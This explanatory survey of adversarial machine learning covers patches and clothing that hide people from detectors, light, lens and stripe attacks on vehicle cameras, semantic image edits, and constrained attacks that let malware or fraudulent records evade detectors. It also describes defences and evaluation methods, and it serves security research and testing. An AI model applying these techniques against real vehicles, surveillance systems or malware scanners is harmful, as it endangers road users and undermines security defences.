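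A classifier only has to label a sign already cropped from the image, while a detector also has to find the sign in the scene. Early tests suggested that altered signs didn't fool detectors, but researchers soon designed attacks that did. Other researchers targeted the detection of people. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) introduced a printed patch that hides the person holding it from YOLOv2, a widely used detector. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives the patch's size as 40 by 40 centimetres.

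Clothing is harder to use than a flat board because cloth wrinkles. Kaidi Xu and colleagues therefore printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it and measured how the squares bent. They then optimised a pattern to work when bent in the same way. In 2019 they reported that it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames, compared with 18% for an earlier design that didn't allow for wrinkles.

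A patch doesn't have to touch the object it hides. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes one that can sit anywhere in the picture and make a detector miss everything else. The patch cut YOLO's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, from 65.7% to 0.02%. That test inserted the patch digitally, so it doesn't show how well a printed version would work.

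### Light and damaged lenses

Some attacks use light and need not leave anything on the object. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a network read a 30 km/h sign as 80. Another attack uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to see. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so the flicker appears as stripes across the sign. A third uses reflective patches that look harmless by day and mislead the network only when a car's headlights shine on them at night.

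The attacker can also tamper with the camera. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a sticker on the lens made a network label a keyboard "computer mouse" from most viewpoints. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes scratching one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which measures distance with two lenses side by side. The scratch caused a streak of light in which the camera measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away, even though the second lens was clean.

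### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

A stereo camera finds the same point in its left and right pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

Z = f · B / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and s the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a fence 30 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. If the fence has identical stripes every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. It then measures a shift of 20 pixels and puts the fence only 15 metres away.

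In September 2026 a team led by Sara Rampazzi reported that this weakness affects both conventional algorithms and neural networks. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the self-driving system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). A small pattern in the right place can cause this error, and so can ordinary fences, without an attacker. The result shows that the failure can happen on a real vehicle, but the announcement gives no success rates.

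Other groups have found that stripes work well. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that plain repeated textures, which fool depth networks in digital tests, do poorly as physical patches. Adding regular gaps between the repeats made the patches much more effective, and they also fooled a commercial Intel RealSense camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a test in which a ground vehicle took about 144 pairs of pictures as it approached each set of patches. The vehicle had no separate depth sensor, so the researchers estimated the correct distances from the pictures.

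### From one network to a working product

A car can still act correctly when one network gives a wrong answer, because it takes many pictures as it approaches a sign and may also use radar or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) presents the first large-scale test of physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some published attacks worked every time against particular functions, but most did much worse than their original results suggested.

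One likely reason is that these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a stop sign, an attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign. An attack that succeeds 85% of the time at each of ten independent moments hides the sign on only about 20% of approaches (0.85¹⁰). The same memory can help an attacker make a fake sign appear. If one detection is enough, an attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment produces a fake sign on about 65% of approaches (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real moments aren't independent, since consecutive frames look alike, so a tester should count whole approaches instead of single frames.

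Attacks on depth estimation can also affect later parts of a driving system. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a vehicle with a pattern that makes it blend into the background in the depth estimate. In a full self-driving perception system, the pattern caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

Few studies test sensors in combination. Shahriar Rahman Khan, Tariqul Islam and Raiful Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception in another paper titled *SoK*. Most of the studies covered attacks on one type of sensor, and the reviewers criticise the field for limited real-world testing and short-term evaluations. They tested their own attack on combined sensors only in simulation. It uses an infrared laser and false LiDAR signals.

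Adding a sensor makes an attack harder only if the system can detect contradictions between the sensors' data. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that avoids creating such a contradiction. A camera measures the direction of a car ahead more accurately than its distance, so the attacker adds false LiDAR points in the same direction but at a different distance. The data from both sensors then seem to show the same car, and the system may place it at the wrong distance. Gupta and Passerone list standardised tests of complete vision systems as future work.

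### A wrapped car and a licence-plate camera

A single test on a commercial product can also be weak evidence. In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and had it driven past a licence-plate camera made by Flock, a US surveillance company. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports his claims that he had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), the camera recorded the Yaris but apparently didn't classify it as a car.

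Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reported less impressive results a few weeks later. The camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen said it saves a photograph only at 75% or above. The camera still detected the car when its body was wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. It stopped triggering only when the wrap also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. The test shows that a physical pattern can stop a commercial camera from responding, but success against open-source detectors was a poor guide to how much of the car the pattern had to cover.

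### Defences against patches

A defender who knows the largest possible patch can hide every place where it might be. *PatchCleanser* (2021) does this with any image classifier:

1. Choose a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely.
2. Classify the picture once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority answer and classify the picture again with every possible second mask. If the minority answer never changes, return it.
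4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The result is provably correct if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. One mask hides the patch, and with that mask in place the answer is right whichever second mask is added, so a right answer in the minority passes step 3. A wrong minority answer can't pass, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the right answer.

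On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%, meaning that no permitted patch could change the correct answer on 62.1% of the test pictures. The guarantee assumes a single square patch covering at most 2% of the picture. The person-hiding patch, at 40 by 40 centimetres, would be too large in a scene two metres wide and two metres high, where it would cover 4%. The guarantee also doesn't cover several stickers on one sign, and it applies to classifiers, not to detectors that have to find people in a scene. The defence also takes more computation, because its 36 masks require at least 36 classifications per picture.

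Masks of this size don't help against a streak of light across the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* tested three other defences. Removing the glare reduced the error but could also erase real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the error worse. Adversarial training failed once the attacker optimised the scratch against the retrained network. Checking the lens itself may work better, because it doesn't rely on the depth estimate that the attack has corrupted.

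Rampazzi's team likewise tried to fix the cause of the stereo errors instead of training on more striped pictures. For conventional algorithms, they wrote software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle.

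## Making semantic attacks on images

Stickers, patches and projected stripes add something to a scene. Semantic attacks on image files usually alter what a picture already contains, such as the colour of a frog or the apparent age of a face. Most of them have the same form. The attacker picks a transformation T with a few adjustable parameters a, then searches for values of a such that

C(T(x, a)) ≠ y

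while a person would still label the edited picture y. Turning every colour in a CIFAR-10 picture by the same angle takes one parameter, while a pixel-level attack has 3,072 values to choose. The resulting pixel changes can still be huge. An orange pixel with red, green and blue values of (1, 0.5, 0) becomes pure green, (0, 1, 0), when its hue turns by 90 degrees. That is an ℓ∞ change of 1, the largest possible.

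### A search over one parameter

Suppose a tester rotates the hue of a frog picture in steps of 60 degrees and records the margin at each angle. The margin is the score for "frog" minus the highest score for any other class, so the classifier is wrong when the margin is negative. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Hue shift | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
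| Margin | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

All six answers are correct, but the margin is lowest at 120°, so the tester looks more closely around that angle.

| Hue shift | 130° | 140° | 150° | 160° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The classifier fails between about 134° and 154°. Someone who tried only the first six angles would have called the picture robust. Following the gradient could also miss the failure, because the margin falls in both directions from 0° and an attacker who moved towards 300° would get stuck there at a margin of 1.8. The failing range covers 20 of the 360 degrees, so 50 random guesses have about a 94% chance of hitting it.

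Trying many values is practical for one or two parameters. With six parameters and ten values for each, there are a million combinations, so the attacker usually needs gradients.

### Colour shifts, rotations and warps

The recolouring attack by Hosseini and Poovendran changes a picture's hue and saturation. It keeps brightness the same because people recognise objects more by shape than by colour. Each random trial could shift the hue by any amount, but the range of saturation shifts began at zero and widened with each trial, so the search tried more natural-looking pictures first. For more than 14% of pictures, one random hue shift was enough to fool the network.

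Two parameters give the attacker little control over which wrong answer the model gives. Hosseini and Poovendran made the model predict a chosen class 35.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time on ImageNet.

Rotating and shifting a picture takes three parameters: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. Rotation can leave black corners that make the edit obvious, and large angles can change the correct answer, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameters* (2021) describes a related attack that transforms the picture according to the positions of three chosen points. The attack limits how far the points can move and uses a second network to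 keep the result looking natural.

Smooth warping gives the attacker more freedom. In an attack by Chaowei Xiao and colleagues, each pixel gets its own small displacement, and neighbouring pixels have to move similarly. A 224 × 224 picture has about 100,000 of these numbers to adjust, so the attacker uses gradients to set them. In tests by Bhattad and colleagues, warping fooled the network it was made for every time, but the same warped pictures fooled two other networks only 5% and 9% of the time.

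### New colours and textures

A hue shift recolours the grass and the sky along with the frog. Bhattad and colleagues wanted to change only colours that could plausibly be different, such as that of an umbrella. They used a network that colours black-and-white photographs with the help of hints, which are small patches of colour supplied by a user. Their attack, cAdv, works as follows:

1. Keep the picture's lightness and discard its colours.
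2. Group the original colours into eight clusters, and measure how certain the colouring network is about each one. It is fairly certain that a road is grey, for example, but not what colour an umbrella is.
3. Take 50 hints from the clusters with the most certain colours, so that these areas stay close to the original.
4. Use gradients to adjust the colours and positions of the hints until the classifier gives the chosen wrong answer.

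Changing the colouring network itself produced stronger but unrealistic colours. In one picture the road turned blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it "tench", a fish. The added colours were often those common in photographs of the target class, which suggests that classifiers rely on typical background colours.

Their second attack, tAdv, copies texture from another picture. It measures texture by how strongly pairs of a network's features occur together, wherever they are in the picture. It then changes the original so that its measurements move towards those of the other picture. A second term in the loss pushes the classifier towards the target class. The best source of texture was a picture of the target class that already resembled the original, because the attack then had less to change.

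On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, both attacks made three undefended networks predict the attacker's chosen class at least 98% of the time. They also transferred better than pixel-level attacks. Images that cAdv made using one network worked against two others 29% and 31% of the time, compared with 17% and 13% for a many-step pixel attack.

Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 online workers pairs of original and altered pictures for three seconds and asked which was real. If workers couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the altered one half the time. They picked it 43% to 48% of the time for cAdv, depending on the settings, 41% to 43% for tAdv, and about 50% for pixel-level attacks. People therefore noticed the new colours and textures slightly more often than the pixel changes.

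### Editing the attributes of a face

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker change named attributes of a face, such as age or glasses. It mainly uses Fader Networks, a type of image generator. One part of a Fader Network encodes the face without the attribute, and another rebuilds the face from this code and a number that sets the attribute. Changing the number should therefore add glasses, for example, without changing the rest of the face.

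The attack feeds the rebuilt face to the classifier and computes a loss. It then follows the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the attribute numbers, adjusts them and repeats until the classifier's answer changes. The target classifier labels photographs of celebrities as male or female, and its accuracy without an attack was 99.7%. The table gives its accuracy on 500 test faces after the attack. For comparison, Joshi and colleagues made ten random edits of each face and used the one with the highest loss.

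| Attributes the attacker could change | Accuracy after gradient search | Accuracy after ten random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Five attributes, second generator | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes, second generator | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Controlling several attributes usually made the attack stronger. Gradient search generally did more damage than random edits, but on the second generator, AttGAN, ten random edits did more damage than gradient search with five attributes, so a tester should run both kinds of attack.

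Joshi and colleagues also report that their best attack beat PGD, which left 26.2% accuracy, and a search over rotations and shifts, which left 41%. The comparison with PGD is weak because they allowed the pixel attacks an ℓ∞ change of 1.74, which covers every possible change if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and nearly every change if they run from −1 to 1, so a well-tuned PGD attack should have succeeded almost every time.

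The study has no human ratings, even though some edits could change the correct answer. The attributes for AttGAN include a moustache, and a person might well label a woman's face "male" once it has one. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate, so an edit meant to change only age may alter other features. The 1% figure is how often the classifier kept its original answer, but some of its new answers may have been reasonable.

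SemanticAdv, an attack from the same year by Haonan Qiu and colleagues, also edits facial attributes such as hair colour. Some later papers use that name for Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift, so a tester comparing results should check which attack the name refers to.

### Searching a generator's latent space

An attacker can also do without named attributes. Many image generators work with a latent code, a compressed list of numbers from which a decoder builds the picture. Small changes to the code tend to produce smooth changes to the picture instead of grainy noise. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, used the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion, a well-known diffusion model, to attack networks they treated as unknown. They encoded each picture as a code z and changed z to minimise

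−E[L(f(t(D(z))), y)] + λ · mean(max(0, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε))

Here D is the decoder, x′ = D(z) is the resulting picture, f is a substitute network and t is a random resizing and cropping. The first term raises the substitute's average loss over these transformations, as in expectation over transformation. The second term penalises changes in value larger than ε = 16/255 but still allows them. The attack takes 150 steps and smooths the changes to the code every ten steps.

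Shaar and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested the results on nine networks, including the substitute. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the average success rate was 89.9%, compared with 83.4% for the best earlier attack. The difference was larger for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where the rates were 71.3% and 49.5%. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to the smooth changes, which depend less on the details of one network's design.

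The pictures from Latent Transfer Attack did not look natural. Eight people viewed pictures one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the clean pictures original, but only 19.0% of those from Latent Transfer Attack. The figure was 57.0% for DiffAttack, an earlier diffusion-based attack, but that attack succeeded only 51.1% of the time on average. Without the smoothing, Latent Transfer Attack succeeded 98.2% of the time but damaged the pictures even more visibly. Eight people are too few for precise figures, but the gap between 19.0% and 91.5% is too wide to be chance.

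It is debatable whether this attack is semantic, since it doesn't change any particular property such as colour or pose. It isn't confined to a norm ball either. The reported difference between the original and altered pictures implies a typical change of about 20/255 per pixel value, more than the intended limit of 16/255. Encoding and decoding a picture without any attack changes its pixel values by about 13/255.

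In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) catalogue 18 papers on diffusion attacks against image classifiers. They distinguish attacks that alter a picture's latent code from attacks that use the classifier's gradient to steer the denoising. Latent Transfer Attack uses only a diffusion model's encoder and decoder, while other attacks also use its denoising steps.

### Replacing distance with a learned distribution

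Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, give pixel-level and semantic attacks a common formula. They treat an adversarial example as a random sample from

p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′)

The first factor, p_vic, is large for pictures that the classifier assigns to the attacker's target class. The second, p_dis, is large for pictures that count as close to the original. If closeness is measured by squared ℓ2 distance, p_dis is a normal distribution centred on the original, and the attack is an ordinary pixel-level one.

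They propose learning p_dis from examples of changes that preserve the meaning. Suppose one candidate shows the frog moved slightly to the left, and another shows it in place under grainy noise. To use invented numbers again, a learned p_dis might give the moved frog a weight of 0.2 and the noisy one 0.001. If p_vic gives them 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.06 and 0.0009, so the attack would produce the moved frog about 67 times as often. A learned distribution can thus favour moving the frog, even though this changes the pixels much more than the noise does.

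The researchers learned the distribution in two ways. For handwritten digits, they trained a generative model on scaled, rotated and bent copies of the original, so they decided which changes preserve the meaning. For photographs, they fine-tuned a diffusion model on the one original picture and relied on its earlier training to capture what pictures generally look like. At each denoising step, their attack, AdvPP, also changes the picture to make the target class more likely. AdvPP is slow because it requires fine-tuning a model for every picture.

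The strength of this push is adjustable. Raising it from the lowest to the highest of three settings increased the attack's success rate against ResNet-50 from 84.5% to 91.3% on 1,000 photographs, but also made the edits easier to spot. When people saw both versions and had to pick the edited one, the share who wrongly picked the original fell from 31.2% to 25.4%.

Widening p_dis gives the attacker more images to choose from. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) does this by replacing the single original with a set of pictures of the same thing, such as one particular corgi in different poses and places. The attack then generates a new picture of the corgi instead of editing an existing one. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses the same framework for defence, training the classifier to push p_vic and p_dis apart.

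The formula also shows a problem: an attack that seeks a high p_vic may add parts of a cat to the picture, because many of the pictures that a good classifier confidently labels "cat" really do show cats. When Zhang, Zhang and Wischik used ordinary ℓ2 distance to attack an adversarially trained network for digits, the results contained traces of both the original digit and the target. To guard against this, one of the corgi attack's two selection rules picks, among equally successful pictures, the one with the lowest probability for the target class, because the others are more likely to have drifted away from the corgi.

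### Checking that the label still holds

A semantic edit can make a picture's original label wrong, which a small pixel change rarely does, so someone has to check what the edited picture shows. Suppose an attack changes the model's answer on 90 of 100 pictures, but people still see the original object in only 60 of those 90. The attack success rate is then 60%, because the model's new answer may be right in the other 30 cases.

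Some datasets make it easy to change an image's correct label by mistake. ImageNet has separate classes for red foxes and grey foxes, so removing the colour from a picture of a red fox could change its correct label. Other labels are so similar that switching between them hardly matters. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) deals with these by grouping labels by meaning and not letting the attack choose a new label from the same group.

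Checking that an edited picture still fits its original label is different from checking that it looks unedited. An attack that turns a frog bright purple leaves it recognisable as a frog but obviously edited, while one that turns it into a convincing toad makes the label wrong without leaving visible signs of editing. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if people give the edited picture its original label and rate it about as real as unedited pictures, but its experiments measured only how real the pictures looked.

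In those experiments, 346 people each rated 50 real and 50 edited photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fazlija and colleagues counted edits as imperceptible only if they could show that the average ratings of real and edited photographs differed by no more than 0.2. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, because a small study can easily miss a real one. They also had GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, rate every picture on the same scale, and ranked the attacks by eight automatic measures of image quality.

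| Attack | Human rating, edited | Human rating, real | Edits detected by GPT-4o | Metric points (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% | 21 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% | 31 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% | 21 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% | 17 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% | 11 |

People noticed all six attacks. Even for AdvPP, the gap between real and edited pictures was 1.11, more than five times the limit. The automatic metrics gave the most points to Natural Color Fool, which recolours parts of a scene in colours meant to be realistic, although people found its edits the most obvious. The best single metric rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings.

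Similarity metrics are no better as a test of meaning. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes altering pictures of exercises to stop students from cheating with AI. The altered pictures scored only 0.58 on SSIM, a common similarity measure on which identical pictures score 1. But when three annotators compared 300 pairs, they found the same answerable content in both versions in 97.8% of the judgments that weren't "unsure". Attacks that generate a picture from a label have no original to compare it with. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* therefore measures similarity to a non-adversarial example picture, but that similarity can't establish what the generated picture shows either.

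A vision-language judge costs much less than a panel of people. Fazlija and colleagues estimated about $5 for nearly 3,000 pictures, compared with about $293 for a human study. GPT-4o detected most edits from four of the attacks but missed about 70% of those from AdvPP. Much newer models may do better. But the judge is also a neural network, so an edit that fools the classifier may fool the judge too. The judge is useful for rejecting obvious failures before people see the rest.

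Human ratings also depend heavily on the test. People picked cAdv pictures as real nearly half the time in the study by Bhattad and colleagues, but only 16.9% of the time in the one by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik. In SCOOTER, by Fazlija and colleagues, they rated cAdv pictures close to "definitely modified". Bhattad and colleagues showed each pair for only three seconds, while Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, which may have required larger changes. A rating published with an attack is therefore a poor guide to how the attack's pictures will look when it is used against another model.

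A good realism rating also doesn't show that the label is right. ACA had the second-smallest gap between real and edited pictures in SCOOTER, but Fazlija and colleagues found that its pictures only vaguely resembled the originals. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) checks the label more directly, by having online workers label each generated picture and counting the attack as successful only if they name the intended class.

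A tester can do the same for edited pictures:

1. Show people only the edited picture and ask what it shows, with "unsure" as an option. Seeing the original next to it could suggest the answer.
2. Include some unedited pictures, to find out how often people disagree with the dataset's labels anyway.
3. Count the attack as successful only if most people give the original label and the model gives a clearly different one.
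4. If the attacker has to avoid suspicion, ask separately whether the picture looks edited.

When there are too many pictures to check them all, the tester can have people label a random sample of the apparent successes. If they find no changed labels among 100 pictures, the true share of changed labels is probably below 3% (95% confidence).

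## Attacking records, programs and text without breaking their rules

Unlike an edited photograph, which is still a valid image, an edited record may describe something that cannot exist. Anyone testing a fraud detector, a malware scanner or a spam filter therefore has to check both that each altered input follows the rules of its domain and whether the model gets it wrong.

### Four kinds of rule

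| Rule | Example | How an attack can obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Some features cannot change | A borrower cannot edit a credit bureau's records | Leave those features out of the search |
| Each value has a type and a range | A connection uses exactly one protocol | Round or clip numbers, and keep one category |
| Features depend on one another | Open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts | Recalculate the dependent features, or penalise violations |
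| The input must still do its job | Malware must still run and do its harm | Allow only safe changes, then run the program |

Attacks designed for images change every value a little, which causes problems for fields whose type allows only certain values. Many datasets store a connection's protocol as three yes-or-no fields, one each for TCP, UDP and ICMP. For a TCP connection the fields are 1, 0 and 0, and a gradient step might turn them into 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The usual repair sets the largest of the three to 1 and the others to 0. Here that restores the original protocol and undoes the attack's changes to those fields.

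*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* reviews 53 studies. Of these, 38 enforced types and ranges, and 33 kept certain features fixed. Only 13 did both and also enforced relations between features.

Only six studies explicitly tried to preserve the record's meaning so that its original label stayed correct. Changing an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" may break no rule, but a bank that then refuses the loan has made no mistake. Klim Kireev and colleagues, whose work the review covers, think this requirement does not suit tabular data, because an attacker who succeeds with a possible record is a threat even if the correct label has changed. That is reasonable for fraud, where the victim loses the money either way, but less so for credit scoring, because an applicant who really pays off a debt deserves a better score.

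### Keeping the numbers consistent

Suppose an intrusion detector receives a record of a network connection that carried 1,000 packets in 10 seconds, a rate of 100 per second. An attacker finds that the detector would classify the record as harmless if the rate were 60. Lowering only the rate produces an impossible record, because 1,000 packets in 10 seconds is still 100 per second. The attacker can fix this by lengthening the connection to 1,000 / 60, or about 16.7 seconds, but then has to test the record again, because the detector may also use the duration and score longer connections as more suspicious.

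Loans have a similar rule. The monthly instalment on an amount A over n months is

A · r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

where r is the monthly interest rate. At 12% a year r is 0.01, and a loan of 10,000 over 36 months costs 332.14 a month. If an attack lowers the interest to 11%, the instalment must become 327.39.

The new record is consistent, but a borrower may be unable to produce it, since the lender usually sets the interest rate. A test of what borrowers can do should leave the rate at 12% and change something they control, such as the loan amount they request. Asking for 9,900 instead of 10,000 gives an instalment of 328.82.

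### Changing the real object

A detector works from a feature vector, a list of numbers that software computes from a real connection, file or program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish attacks on the feature vector from attacks in the "problem space", where the attacker changes the real object. The two are almost the same for a photograph, because the pixels are the features, but very different for an Android app. A detector may record only whether the app contains certain permissions, web addresses and components, and no general procedure turns an altered list of these back into a working app.

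"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" recommends that anyone designing a problem-space attack state which changes a program can make automatically, what the altered object must still do, whether it has to look ordinary to an analyst, and which clean-up steps it must survive. One earlier attack only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions. The malware still worked, but a scanner could undo the attack by detecting permissions the app never used.

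Changing a real object often changes more features than the attacker wants. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where z is the original object, T is the change made to it, and φ is the software that extracts the features. The original feature vector is x, and δ is the change the attacker wanted. The last term, η, covers the side effects, meaning every other feature that changed because the object had to stay valid.

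Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and reports malware if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 1.2. Adding a harmless component with a weight of −1.5 would lower the score to −0.3 by itself, but the component needs two others to run, and their weights total 0.5. The finished app scores 0.2, so the detector still reports it.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if some permitted change to its feature vector also fools the model. Proving that no such change exists would therefore rule out attacks on the real object. But a feature vector that fools the model does not guarantee a real attack, because there may be no way to build an object with those features. Attackers who can set every feature freely, as they can with pixels, don't have this problem.

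Their own attack copies working code from harmless apps into malware. It finds the code behind a useful feature, then collects all the functions that code calls and, by tracing backwards, the statements that supply its inputs. It only adds code, so the malicious part keeps working. In tests on a dataset of 170,000 apps, the attack got past both DREBIN, a well-known Android malware detector, and a hardened version of DREBIN. Making an altered app took a few minutes on average. The tests assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, but the attack produced apps rather than just feature vectors, so the results are much stronger evidence of a real threat.

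### The steps of a constrained attack

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, build a domain's rules into a gradient attack called CAPGD. It tries to maximise

L(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

where L is the usual loss for a record x with label y. Each penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule ω, and it grows as the record moves further from obeying it. If a record lists 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total, the penalty might be 2. The attack works as follows:

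1. Take a gradient step that raises the loss and lowers the penalties.
2. Project the record back into the norm ball if the total change exceeds the limit.
3. Repair the record by recalculating every feature that an equation determines, such as the instalment.
4. Repeat, halving the step size when progress slows, as Auto-PGD does.
5. Check the final record against all the rules. If it breaks any of them, count the attack as a failure.

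CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, which lowers the risk of getting stuck among invalid records.

How a tester writes an equation determines which value the repair changes. If an attack lowers the rate from 100 to 60, the rule "duration = packets / rate" makes the repair set the duration to 16.7 seconds. With "rate = packets / duration", the repair sets the rate back to 100, so the attack has to change the duration or the number of packets instead.

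CAPGD follows the gradient, which sometimes fails to lead to a wrong answer. The full attack, CAA, therefore runs CAPGD first and then tries MOEVA, an older search attack, on the records where CAPGD failed. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and mutates a population of altered records, keeping those that come closest to causing a wrong answer while changing little and breaking no rules. It needs no gradients but is much slower. For one phishing detector, CAPGD took about 1 second, MOEVA 75 seconds and CAA 17 seconds.

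Simonetto and colleagues attacked five types of neural network on four datasets. They altered only records of the critical class, such as phishing sites and rejected loans. The table gives the percentage of these records that five of the networks still classified correctly.

| Data | Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
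| Loans | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Intensive-care patients | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet traffic | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Botnet traffic | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

CAPGD's predecessor used the same kind of penalties but reduced its step size on a fixed schedule. It left the phishing detector in the first row with 91.9% accuracy, so a tester who relied on it would have judged a very weak model to be robust.

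The botnet data has 360 rules that relate features to one another, and CAPGD failed there against every network. Search succeeded against some of them, but only when it ran long enough. RLN's accuracy was 94.0% after 100 rounds of search and zero after 1,000. VIME's accuracy also fell to zero, while TabTransformer and STG withstood even the longer search.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets from TabularBench, a public benchmark. TabularBench provides rules for each dataset, attacks that obey those rules, and a leaderboard of neural networks. Its datasets range from loan data with 28 features to malware data with 24,222. According to Djilani and colleagues, the benchmark showed that all the networks it covered were vulnerable to realistic attacks.

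Foundation models are a newer kind of model that learns from large numbers of artificial tables. They classify a new record by comparing it with labelled examples in their input, without further training. On the loan data, CAA reduced the accuracy of two leading models, TabPFNv2 to 8.5% and TabICL to 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised model. Replacing some of the labelled examples with adversarial ones raised one foundation model's accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2%. These figures count only one class of record. A model that rejected every loan application would score 100%, so testers also need to measure accuracy on the applications it should approve.

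### Counting impossible inputs

An attack that ignores the rules can make a model look much weaker than it is. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested a network intrusion detector made of decision trees with HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only a model's labels. With no rules enforced, the attack changed the detector's answer on 81.8% of 1,000 records, but some altered records had values as high as 247,739 in fields that can only be 0 or 1. When a program rounded the values in whole-number fields and restored a single category after the attack, the figure fell to 42.9%. Even the lower figure may include some impossible records, because the program didn't check whether the new protocol and connection state could occur together.

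An attacker could achieve more than 42.9%. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, keeps numbers within ranges seen in the data and swaps in combinations of categories that belong together. It changed the model's answer on 89.2% of the records and took 0.17 seconds, compared with 196 seconds for the constrained HopSkipJump.

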